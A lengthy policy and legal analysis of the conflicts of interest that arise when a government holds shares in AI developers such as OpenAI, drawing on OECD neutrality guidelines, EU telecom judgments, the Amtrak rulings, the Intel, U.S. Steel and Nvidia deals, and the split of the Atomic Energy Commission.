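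The OECD asks governments in Guideline III.E not to exempt state-owned enterprises from laws that apply to their competitors, and to treat both alike in tax, debt and regulation. The rule covers exemptions "in law or in practice", so a government breaks it if a safety law applies to every developer but officials rarely enforce it against the state's own. The rule also covers undue disadvantages, so a regulator that delayed the state's company for months just to look impartial would depart from neutrality too.

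A state-owned company can gain an advantage over its rivals even when no official favors it. The OECD notes that lenders sometimes charge state companies less because they assume the state will repay the debts. If that assumption cut the interest rate on $100 billion of borrowing by half a percentage point, the company would save $500 million a year. The OECD wants governments to tell lenders plainly that the state does not back these debts. Customers might also assume that the state backs the company. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, told Axios that a federal stake would give OpenAI "a government stamp of approval".

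Guideline III.E applies only to state-owned enterprises, so it would not cover a company in which the state held a 5 percent stake without control. The OECD's 2021 Recommendation on Competitive Neutrality is broader. It defines neutrality as a level playing field for "all enterprises", whatever their ownership, location or legal form, according to the OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit*. A government that favored OpenAI over Anthropic would depart from the Recommendation whether it owned 60 percent of OpenAI, 5 percent or none of it.

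The Recommendation isn't binding, however, and it accepts that public policy will sometimes require exceptions. The US government would probably claim one for national security, its usual justification for export controls. The toolkit gives officials questions to help them find rules that might distort competition and need detailed analysis, but it does not declare particular policies unacceptable.

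### Decisions that could cost a rival money

A regulator can approve more than one AI model, so a rival to the state's company would lose mainly through delay. Suppose two developers submit similar models in the same week, and the regulator clears the state's company in two weeks and its competitor in eight. The competitor loses six weeks of sales, and it loses customers for longer if they sign annual contracts with the state's company in the meantime. However, unequal treatment does not by itself show a conflict of interest. In June 2026 the government imposed controls on Anthropic's models but only asked OpenAI to wait, and it owned shares in neither company.

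Export licenses give officials several ways to discriminate between the owned company and its rivals, since a license can specify the country, the customer and the conditions. If one developer could sell to a foreign government six months before its rivals, it might win a contract lasting years. Officials could also base a general rule on a feature that only one company's models have.

Safety tests give officials similar discretion. Suppose they measure how often a model can break into a protected computer system, and the state's company scores 28 percent while its rival scores 32 percent. A limit of 30 percent would stop only the rival, and a limit of 35 percent would stop neither. Both limits might be defensible, but officials who chose one after seeing the scores would also be deciding whether to stop the rival. Publishing the limit before testing would remove much of that discretion.

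Government contracts are different because the state has a financial reason to favor its own company. If a developer bids $1 billion for a federal contract and expects a $200 million profit, a state that owns 5 percent of the company has a claim to $10 million of that profit. A purchasing official who counted that money would reject a rival's bid that was up to $10 million cheaper. Guideline III.G calls for open bidding with objective criteria, and an official following it would compare the bids as if the state owned neither company. The possible bias is 1 percent of the price, far smaller than what a delayed release could cost.

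In merger control, a shareholding could lead officials to let the state's company buy a start-up that they would stop a rival from buying. The shareholding also gives the state a reason to allow mergers that raise prices, because the state shares in the extra profit.

The OECD says state companies should not get energy, water, land or access to data on better terms than private competitors. Electricity and land for data centers are scarce, so giving a site or grid connection to one developer can mean that another waits. Public data is the easiest case to judge because sharing a government dataset with a second developer costs almost nothing. A refusal therefore needs an explanation other than scarcity, such as privacy or security.

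Under Guideline III.B, competitors should be able to take complaints to an unbiased court or tribunal without fearing retaliation from the officials who manage the state's shares. This would be difficult for AI developers. A company that releases several models a year has to return to the same regulator each time, so it may accept an unfair decision to avoid a worse one later. American export controls are even harder to challenge because Congress exempted them from the court review that applies to most federal agency decisions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but the grounds for one are much narrower.

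### Sellers that approve their rivals' products

European courts have dealt with a more direct conflict, in which a company that sells a product also decides whether its competitors may sell theirs. In the 1980s many of Europe's state telephone monopolies ran the network, sold telephones and approved other companies' telephones for use on it.

The European Commission's *Directive 88/301/EEC* (1988) required member states to give the approval of telephones, fax machines and similar equipment to a body independent of every company selling telecommunications goods or services by July 1989. The Commission cited the "obvious conflict of interest" in letting a seller approve equipment. France asked the European Court of Justice to annul the directive. In its 1991 judgment, known as Terminal Equipment, the Court struck down other parts but upheld the requirement of an independent body.

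The second 1991 case began when the retailer GB-Inno-BM sold cheap telephones that the RTT, Belgium's state telephone company, had not approved. The RTT had a monopoly on each customer's first telephone but competed with shops for the second. It sued the retailer for not warning customers that they could not connect the telephones to the network. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (Darmon, 1989), which gave the Court independent advice before it ruled, begins with the saying that "no-one can be both a judge and a party".

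Darmon nevertheless thought the RTT's double role did not in itself break the rules on free trade between member states. He wanted evidence of how the RTT had used its power, and he wanted any supplier it turned down to be able to appeal to a court. The Court agreed that suppliers needed a right of appeal, but it went further under the competition rules, deciding that a state may not give a company the power to set and check standards for its own competitors' equipment. The European Court of Justice's *Procureur du Roi v Jean-Marie Lagauche and others* (1993) restates the reasoning from both 1991 judgments that fair competition requires equal opportunity, which companies lack when one of them writes the specifications, monitors compliance and approves the others' products.

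MOTOE, a Greek motorcycling association, brought a similar case about races. Greek law required the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that organized races itself and earned money from sponsorship and advertising. ELPA never gave its consent, so MOTOE's application failed. In 2008 the Court ruled that a state breaks the competition rules if it grants exclusive rights that create a risk of abuse, so MOTOE did not have to show that ELPA had acted unfairly. *Case C-49/07, Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v. Elliniko Dimosio*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that the Court also gave weight to the fact that ELPA's own races needed no such consent and that nobody could review its decisions. The advocate general accepted that safety could justify refusing a race, but objected to letting a competitor decide this without any controls.

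The Court applied related reasoning to private organizations when FIFA and UEFA, which govern football and run their own competitions, tried to stop a new Super League. According to the European Court of Justice's *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions* (2023), a dominant organization with power over its competitors' access to a market must exercise that power using transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. FIFA and UEFA had no such criteria. The Court did not order anyone to approve the Super League. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2024), the struggle over UEFA's power would continue.

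### When a ministry approves and its company sells

The judgments in GB-Inno-BM and MOTOE would probably not apply to a government that held 5 percent of an AI developer and reviewed the models of that developer's rivals. In both cases the competitor itself gave or withheld approval, whereas here a government department would approve the models and the developer would only compete.

The European Court of Justice case Lagauche concerned sellers and owners of cordless telephones and walkie-talkies. Belgium's telecommunications minister authorized people to possess radio equipment and set the technical requirements for selling it, while the RTT, the state telephone company, only checked that equipment met them. The Court held that the Treaty rule covered measures concerning public companies, or companies with special rights, and could not be used against a minister's ordinary power to authorize.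 By analogy, the rule would not cover a commerce secretary who decided on model releases.

The 1988 directive was stricter than the Treaty. In Lagauche the European Court of Justice held that Belgium had breached the directive by leaving even the checking of some equipment to the RTT. On the same day the Court decided *Criminal proceedings against Annick Neny, née Taillandier* (1993), about a woman whom French prosecutors had charged with selling unapproved fax machines. France had moved approvals out of the directorate that ran the telephone network and into a new directorate of the same ministry. The Court ruled that directorates of a single authority "cannot be regarded as independent of each other". Under a similar rule for AI, the Commerce Department could not meet the independence requirement by having one bureau hold OpenAI's shares and another review the models.

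The Court also confirmed in that case that part of a ministry can count as a public company if it carries on a business. A lawyer might therefore argue that the department holding the shares is itself a competitor. But in a 2006 case about Italian banking foundations, the Court decided that simply holding shares and collecting dividends is not an economic activity, even for a controlling shareholder, whereas involvement in running the company is. A government with 5 percent of OpenAI and no director would not be engaged in an economic activity under that ruling, but one whose director pressed for changes in the company's strategy might be.

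Article 6 of the European Electronic Communications Code, which the EU adopted in 2018, requires telecommunications regulators to be legally distinct from, and functionally independent of, every company that provides networks or services. A member state that retains "ownership or control" of such a company must also ensure "effective structural separation" of its regulatory work from its activities as owner or controller.

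Because the article uses the word "or", ownership seems to count even without control, and it sets no minimum percentage. This broad reading fits the article's purpose better than a narrow one, since Germany and France kept large minority stakes in their former monopolies and could still gain from favoring them. A government could still argue that owning a few shares is not the same as owning the company. The wording would be a good starting point for an AI rule meant to cover small stakes, though the rule should say explicitly that any shareholding counts.

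The World Trade Organization's Reference Paper on telecommunications is a set of principles that dozens of governments, including the United States, have adopted as trade commitments. It requires a regulator to be "separate from, and not accountable to," any supplier of basic telecommunications services. A ministry that regulates telecommunications can own an entire telephone company and still meet that test, because the company is accountable to the ministry, not the reverse. The paper also requires regulators' decisions to be impartial toward everyone in the market. That would cover favoritism toward a company in which the state owns a stake of any size, but only another government could bring a complaint, and it would have to show that a decision was partial.

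None of these telecommunications rules applies to AI models, and EU law does not bind the United States.

### Amtrak and the freight railroads

The closest American precedent concerns Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. Its trains run mostly on tracks that freight companies own, and they compete with freight trains for use of those tracks. In 2008 Congress gave Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration joint authority to write performance standards, including standards for delays that the freight companies cause, according to Justia's *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015). If the two could not agree, either could request binding arbitration. Freight companies that delayed Amtrak's trains could have to pay damages.

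The freight companies first argued that Amtrak was a private company and so could not regulate anyone. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. The freight companies then argued that even a government body should not make rules for its competitors if it has money at stake. The D.C. Circuit (2016) accepted this and held that the law violated the constitutional right to due process.

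In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), Judge Brown described Amtrak as a for-profit corporation that the president indirectly controls. She reasoned that Congress may give rule-making power to official bodies because courts presume that "their loyalties lie with the public good, not their private gain" (quoted in Courthouse News). That presumption does not cover a company that seeks a profit, even if the government owns it.

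Two years later, the D.C. Circuit narrowed the consequences in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018) by striking out the arbitration clause and letting the rest of the law stand. Without the clause, Amtrak could no longer impose a standard that the railroad agency opposed. A self-interested company can therefore help write rules for its competitors, as long as a disinterested agency can reject them.

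The ruling offers little help to a rival of a company in which Commerce owns 5 percent. Commerce would rely on Brown's statement that the government, unlike Amtrak, "is not a business that aims to increase its bottom line". A rival could reply that an official who watches the value of a $62.5 billion shareholding is not disinterested, but this would extend the decision well beyond its facts. The Amtrak rule would matter much more if the government gave OpenAI a binding say in the safety tests for its competitors' models, whether or not it owned shares in the company.

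The table shows how these rules would treat three arrangements if governments applied them to AI.

| Rule | The developer helps approve rivals' models | The state controls the developer, and a ministry approves models | The state holds 5% without control, and a ministry approves models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB-Inno-BM and MOTOE | Prohibited if its say is decisive | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| Article 6 of the European code | Prohibited | Prohibited without structural separation | Arguable |
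| WTO Reference Paper | Prohibited | Allowed if decisions are impartial | Allowed if decisions are impartial |
| Amtrak rulings | Prohibited if no disinterested agency can refuse | Uncertain | Probably allowed |

In the 5 percent case, existing law would leave the government to set its own limits, apart from the WTO's requirement of impartiality and perhaps the European code.

### If every leading developer gave 5 percent

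Altman's proposal that every leading American developer give up the same share of its equity is a possible remedy, because the government would then have less reason to favor one of them. Suppose a ruling moves $20 billion of value from company A to company B. A state that owns 5 percent of A alone loses $1 billion. If it owns 5 percent of both, a $1 billion gain on B offsets that loss.

The stakes have to be equal as percentages, not in dollars. If the government held $62.5 billion of shares in each company, it would own 5 percent of OpenAI but only about 4.2 percent of Anthropic at late-2026 valuations. A ruling that moved $20 billion of value from OpenAI to Anthropic would reduce the total value of the government's shares by about $170 million. Equal percentages would become unequal as companies issued new shares. The $20 billion that OpenAI hopes to raise privately would reduce a 5 percent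 stake to about 4.9 percent unless the government received more shares.

Equal stakes would also weaken the state's interest in hurrying a single model to market. If a delay cost the state $1.7 billion on its OpenAI shares, and rivals in the same scheme gained four-fifths of what OpenAI lost, the state's net loss would be only about $340 million. The proposal would work well for decisions about one company at a time.

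It works badly for rules that affect the whole industry, as the table shows.

| Event | State owns 5% of A alone | State owns 5% of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling moves $20 billion from A to B | Loses $1 billion | No change |
| A safety rule costs A and B $50 billion each | Loses $2.5 billion | Loses $5 billion |
| A newcomer's cheaper model takes $20 billion of value from each | Loses $1 billion | Loses $2 billion |
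| A and B merge, and higher prices add $20 billion to the value of each | Gains $1 billion | Gains $2 billion |

If a rule costs the two companies $100 billion in total, the state loses $5 billion, twice what it would lose if it owned shares only in A. A regulator that counted this loss in full would adopt the rule only if it prevented another $5 billion of harm. The loss would grow if the state owned shares in more companies. Equal stakes would therefore reduce favoritism among the leading developers but give the government a larger financial interest in regulating all of them lightly.

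The state would also profit if the leading developers competed less with each other and prices rose, which would give antitrust officials the wrong incentive. At Alphabet and Meta the problem would extend beyond AI, because a 5 percent stake in either company would include its advertising business, which antitrust officials also police. The Sanders bill avoids this by making conglomerates split off their AI businesses first.

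Developers outside the scheme would be worse off than under a single stake, since the government would have a financial reason to protect several of their competitors. Someone would have to decide which companies count as "leading", and a start-up too small to join might have to comply with costly rules that the members could easily afford. Open-weight developers, which let anyone download and run their models, push down the prices the members can charge. Some of them could not join because they have no shares to give, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which is a nonprofit.

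Foreign developers would be unlikely to give Washington shares either. The government already has security reasons to restrict some of them, and owning shares in their American rivals would make it harder to tell whether a particular restriction was meant to protect the country or the fund. The OECD's definition of neutrality covers companies wherever they are located, so treating American developers equally would not satisfy it.

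The other large developers showed little interest in the idea and might stay out too. If only OpenAI and one of them joined, the rest of the industry would be in the same position as the newcomers.

A fund that owned shares throughout the economy, as OpenAI suggested in April 2026, would leave the government with much less to gain from protecting AI developers against cheaper competitors. For example, if the fund held 5 percent of both the companies that sell AI services and the companies that buy them, a price cut that moved $40 billion from sellers to buyers would leave its value unchanged. The fund's value would still not reflect harm to households or public hospitals, because it cannot own shares in them.

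## Using regulatory power to obtain shares

Owning shares in a company can bias a government's later decisions about it. The bias can also arise earlier, if officials use a permit, a lenient ruling or money they have already promised to obtain the shares. In *The Shareholder in Chief*, Puri (2026) argues that President Trump built a portfolio this way without a budget for one. Congress did not want to pay for a sovereign wealth fund, but Trump had "good old-fashioned leverage" over companies that needed the administration's help.

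### What happens to a company that refuses

A company can hand over shares to the state in several kinds of deal, which differ mainly in what would have happened if the company had refused.

When the government buys shares, it puts in new money, and the company can look for another investor. The Defense Department's $400 million investment in MP Materials in July 2025 (Rami and Griffin 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*) looks most like this.

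In a subsidy with conditions, the government offers money it does not owe and states its terms before the company commits. According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment to the CHIPS Act that would have required companies to give equity in return for grants, but Congress did not adopt it. An interviewee on PBS News raised a practical objection to such a requirement, saying that the chipmakers were already producing profitably overseas and would have turned down American grants if they had to give up part of the company.

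A company gives shares to the state voluntarily if it would get the same licenses and contracts without giving them. It is acting under pressure if it gives them because officials could otherwise withhold something they had already promised or should decide on other grounds. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened, since they would need to see what happened to a company that refused.

Some deals mix these types. In October 2025 the government agreed to take 10 percent of Trilogy Metals, a Canadian mineral exploration company, in a deal that included approval of a road in Alaska. Rami and Griffin report that without the road, Trilogy could not reach areas where it has mining claims.

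The table shows what officials could withhold in the best-documented cases.

| Deal | What officials could withhold | What the companies gave | Legal basis claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, June 2025 | Approval of its sale to Nippon Steel | A golden share | Power to block or restrict foreign takeovers |
| Nvidia and AMD, August 2025 | Licenses to sell certain AI chips to China | 15% of the revenue | Still unsettled when the deal became public |
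| Intel, August 2025 | Grants awarded in 2024 | 9.9% of its shares, and warrants | Discretion over CHIPS Act grants |
| Nvidia and AMD, from December 2025 | Licenses for more powerful chips | 25% of the revenue | Power to impose tariffs |

### Intel's grants

In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel up to $7.8 billion as it met milestones in building factories. By the end of June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion and requested another $850 million it had already earned. These figures appear in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit that gives one side's account but draws much of its chronology from public documents.

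Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signaled in March 2025 that he might withhold chip grants. On August 7 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, calling him "highly conflicted", after a senator questioned Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Four days later Tan met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary at the White House. Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should be given 10 percent of Intel. He also said Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job". Intel's board approved the deal on August 22.

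In an interview quoted in NTD's *US Seeks Intel Stake in Exchange for Federal Grants*, Lutnick said the government would "deliver the money which was already committed under the Biden administration" and get equity in return.

Intel was in a weaker position than the chipmakers had been before they accepted any grants. By August 2025 it had spent at least $7.865 billion on the subsidized projects, according to its filing, and could not easily move that investment elsewhere. Economists call it a hold-up when one side invests because of a promise and the other then asks for better terms.

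Intel did get something in return for the shares. The Commerce Department paid the remaining $5.695 billion at once. It also dropped the project milestones, its right to a share of any unusually high cash flow, and workforce rules that went beyond existing law. The original contract tied payment to milestones, so Paisner's claim that Intel received "no meaningful consideration" seems too strong for the roughly $4.8 billion that Intel had not yet requested.

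His claim is more convincing for the Secure Enclave program, under which Intel makes chips for defense and intelligence agencies. Intel promised almost 159 million shares for $3.2 billion that the government had already awarded and will pay on the program's existing terms. If the government never pays some of that money, Commerce still keeps half of the corresponding shares.

Paisner calls the Intel deal extortion, while a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee complained that Intel had received billions with "no meaningful strings attached". Both criticisms may be partly right, because Commerce gave up conditions meant to protect workers and taxpayers and received shares that Congress had not told it to ask for.

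Commerce argues that its discretion over grants lets it require equity. Paisner replies that only Congress can authorize the government to own part of a listed company. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable". Commerce moved Paisner's case from Delaware's Chancery Court to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). By late August, Lutnick and Intel's directors had asked the court to dismiss it. A ruling for Paisner would also cast doubt on Commerce's other CHIPS Act investments, such as those in IBM and GlobalFoundries.

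### The U.S. Steel takeover

The president held more power over U.S. Steel, because he could stop the sale. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the president prohibit a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and courts cannot review that finding. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion purchase in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the sale in June, provided that the companies signed a national security agreement. Nippon Steel would have owed U.S. Steel a $565 million fee if the deal had failed, so it had a strong reason to accept the golden share.

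Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* lists U.S. Steel among the equity deals that the administration made "without explicit Congressional authorization". The description fits Intel better, because Congress has authorized the government to attach conditions to foreign takeovers such as U.S. Steel's, although it probably did not have a permanent presidential veto in mind.

The conditions are supposed to reduce a security risk. A veto over moving steel production abroad plausibly does so. Vetoes over changing the company's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh are much harder to justify on national security grounds, and they look like concessions made in exchange for approval.

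### Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses to sell certain AI chips to China, which froze their sales. In early August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, who reportedly told him, "I want you to pay us as a country something." Trump asked for 20 percent of the revenue and settled for 15, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. Commerce began issuing licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip two days after the meeting, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2025).

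The government is supposed to decide export licenses by whether a sale would harm national security. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell to China in April, a payment to the Treasury did not make it safer. Trump defended the arrangement by calling the chip "obsolete", which would be a reason to grant the license without charge.

On December 8 Trump set a higher share for the newer H200, announcing that Nvidia could sell it in China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 Commerce eased its review of license applications for such chips, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on those that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Because most Nvidia chips are made abroad, the government can collect its share of export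 revenue by taxing the chips when they enter the country. *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry executives said the tariff was designed to protect the arrangement from legal challenges.

The government received no shares in either company, but a revenue cut can create a stronger financial interest than a small shareholding. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China, the government would collect $2.5 billion. If half of that revenue were profit, a 5 percent shareholder would have a claim to only $250 million. The revenue cut also depends directly on Commerce's licensing decision, because the government earns nothing if Commerce refuses the license.

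### OpenAI's motives

Nobody has reported that officials demanded shares from OpenAI. The company says it is offering them because the public should share in AI's gains. Trump added a political reason in June 2026, saying that if Americans benefited from AI companies' success, "they're gonna like it better", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

Critics think OpenAI was buying goodwill. The State of AI's *Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the offer became public while the administration was holding back GPT-5.6 and just after 42 state attorneys general opened their investigation. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* reports that Altman had also been urging Congress to fund AI model testing instead of requiring approval for models.

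The officials who could help OpenAI release GPT-5.6 were also the ones who might accept its shares. The model became generally available on July 9, a week after the Financial Times reported the share offer. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman on a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent before the release. He had also approached both of them about the stake.

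The timing does not entirely support the critics. Altman first raised the idea in early 2025, more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6, so that dispute cannot have inspired it. The government cleared the model and lifted its controls on Anthropic's although neither company had handed over shares, so equity was evidently not a condition of approval. A federal shareholding also would not stop the states' investigations, though the administration could take OpenAI's side against them.

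Sebastian Mallaby suggests another motive in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby). He thinks OpenAI wanted to show investors before its IPO that the government would help it win contracts. After the government invested in Intel, he notes, Lutnick reportedly called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Later in 2026, OpenAI had trouble raising as much private money as it wanted, which gives this explanation some support. OpenAI could have had this motive without expecting any favor from a regulator.

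A company can want to share its wealth and please the president at the same time, so no single fact is likely to settle the question. Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Who receives the shares.** OpenAI could give 5 percent of its equity to an independent trust that paid households, without asking Lutnick or Bessent. If it insisted that the shares go to the administration, goodwill would be the more likely motive.
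- **Whom it asks.** Altman took the idea to Sanders and to congressional leaders of both parties in June. Sanders had no power over GPT-5.6, so this favors OpenAI's explanation. Repeating the offer when no federal decision was pending would favor it further.
- **How companies fare afterwards.** If developers that gave shares got faster approvals than developers with similar models that refused, the shares would look like a payment, whatever OpenAI had intended.
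- **What the directors discussed.** Paisner obtained Intel's board minutes under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect company records. OpenAI's investors might be able to do the same, and the minutes could show whether directors connected the gift with a pending approval.

### Export taxes and license fees

The Constitution says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." TechTarget notes that the government may still charge for services such as processing a permit. In United States v. United States Shoe Corp. (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbor. A 15 percent share of chip revenue is open to the same objection because it also depends on the value of the goods. The Tax Policy Center treats it as an export tax.

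The Export Control Reform Act is a more direct obstacle because it provides that "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application for an export license. Lawfare argues that the Nvidia and AMD payments are illegal fees, because Trump's statements suggest that the government would not have issued the licenses without them. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), a former official called the legal authority "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process."

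A company that has paid for a license has little reason to sue over it. Lawfare suggests that others could sue, including rival chipmakers and AI companies that compete with the Chinese buyers. They would still have to overcome the limits Congress has placed on court review of export controls.

These rules would only partly restrict a demand for shares in an AI developer. Shares given in return for an export license would plausibly count as a fee, since the ban would mean little if companies could pay in stock. The tariff the administration used for chips would not help it here, because an American developer has no model to import. But the fee ban covers only export licenses, so it does not apply to requests about a general release, such as the administration's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6.

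### Unconstitutional conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse outright. If the government demands shares, the relevant right is the Fifth Amendment right to compensation for private property that the government takes.

Most of the relevant cases concern building permits. In Nollan v. California Coastal Commission (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not require a family to let the public cross its beachfront in return for a permit to rebuild its house, because the condition did not address the harm the house might do. Later rulings required conditions to be roughly proportional to the harm and applied the test to demands for money. A demand for 5 percent of OpenAI in return for clearing a model would probably fail such a test, because a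 model is equally dangerous whoever owns the shares, while a requirement to fix a security flaw would pass.

It is uncertain whether courts would apply the test to AI models. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court let the government require a pesticide maker to hand over trade secrets in return for registering its products, provided the company knew the terms in advance. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), it ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it took as a condition of letting them sell the rest. The government's case is stronger because a model that can help hackers is more like a pesticide than a raisin. But Monsanto's secrets were data about its products' safety, and a regulator would learn nothing about a model from holding OpenAI's shares.

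The doctrine would not protect a company that truly volunteered its shares. A company that felt pressured would have to prove the pressure in court, against a government whose approval it would need again.

### Whether Congress has to act

Congress has given only a few agencies clear power to hold equity, including the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) describes a bill introduced by Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, that would authorize the administration's equity deals more generally. Such a law would remove the main legal objection to the Intel deal, but the conflict of interest would remain unless the law also barred officials from linking shares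 to licenses or permits.

An agency would need legal authority to accept and keep a gift of shares from OpenAI. One federal law lets the Treasury accept gifts of property such as shares, but only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt. That condition would rule out the permanent fund Altman proposed. Paying the fund's dividends to households would also require an appropriation from Congress. The Commerce Department has a separate power to accept gifts that help its work. If the administration relied on that power, the shares would go to the department that decides whether OpenAI can export its models.

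## What happened when agencies with conflicting roles were split

A department that both held shares in OpenAI and licensed its models would have conflicting roles. Governments have given single agencies similarly conflicting roles before, and have sometimes split the agency later. In the United States, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, and the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima meltdowns, Japan took responsibility for nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

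None of these agencies owned shares in the companies it regulated. The AEC and the Japanese ministry wanted an industry to grow, and the Minerals Management Service collected money from the oil companies whose rigs it inspected. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate λ, the weight a regulator puts on the state's shares, but they are better evidence on whether dividing an agency changes how it regulates.

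### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep making nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and protect the public from radiation. These jobs "proved to be incompatible" in one agency, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), which the AEC's successor published.

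The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that can make more fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

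In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8. On August 2 the commissioners approved a construction permit by three votes to one. They called it "conditional" because the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on those terms, but said that waiting might delay an important program.

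The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the expert panel's report, and it offered a copy to its oversight committee in Congress only if the members kept it confidential. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application.

The AEC's own safety staff supported the permit because they thought tests the company had promised would resolve the panel's questions. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

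A more serious case arose when utilities began ordering much larger reactors. Experts realized that a melted core might break through the containment building, so safety came to depend on the emergency system that floods an overheating core with water. The AEC had planned a test reactor to study such accidents, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor.

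In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on a simulated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests differed from a real reactor in many ways, so they did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee. Utilities wanted faster licenses at the time, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The agency published interim safety rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

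By then the AEC had spent 14 years separating its regulators from its promoters internally. According to GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, the AEC set up a separate regulatory organization in 1957, made it a directorate in 1961, moved its director to another town in 1963 and gave it its own operating budget from 1971. But the same five commissioners still oversaw both sides, and GAO found that weapons and research took up most of their time and money.

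### The first years of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Another agency took over nuclear research and weapons. Both critics of nuclear power and people who expected a specialized agency to license plants faster had wanted the split. The NRC got five commissioners with staggered five-year terms. It also got its own research office, so regulators no longer depended on officials who promoted nuclear power to pay for safety tests.

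Congress told GAO to evaluate the new NRC within five years. The auditors called its performance "slow, indecisive, and cautious" and, in a word, complacent. The NRC relied too heavily on policies it had inherited from the AEC and left the utilities to find and correct most of their own deficiencies. It sometimes replaced a proposed fine with a milder sanction or deliberately kept the fine low.

In March 1979 about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although little radiation escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety its main attention. One serving NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

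The inquiry noted, for example, that the NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license an individual plant without solving the problem. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, part of its overview, the inquiry said the label might be a convenient way to postpone a difficult decision. It also saw the "old AEC attitude" in the NRC's reluctance to apply new safety standards to older plants.

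After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put at least two resident inspectors at every plant site, tightened the training and licensing of operators, and required emergency plans for the surrounding 10 miles. It granted no full-power operating license for more than 16 months. It then granted over 40 in nine years, mostly to plants that had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

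The accident seems to have changed the NRC more than the split did. The split may still have helped, because an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power would probably have found it harder to stop licensing plants for so long. Walker and Wellock argue that the NRC's safety judgments were less likely than the AEC's to lose out to developmental priorities. Both were NRC historians, which may make it less surprising that they agree with the NRC's critics about the AEC.

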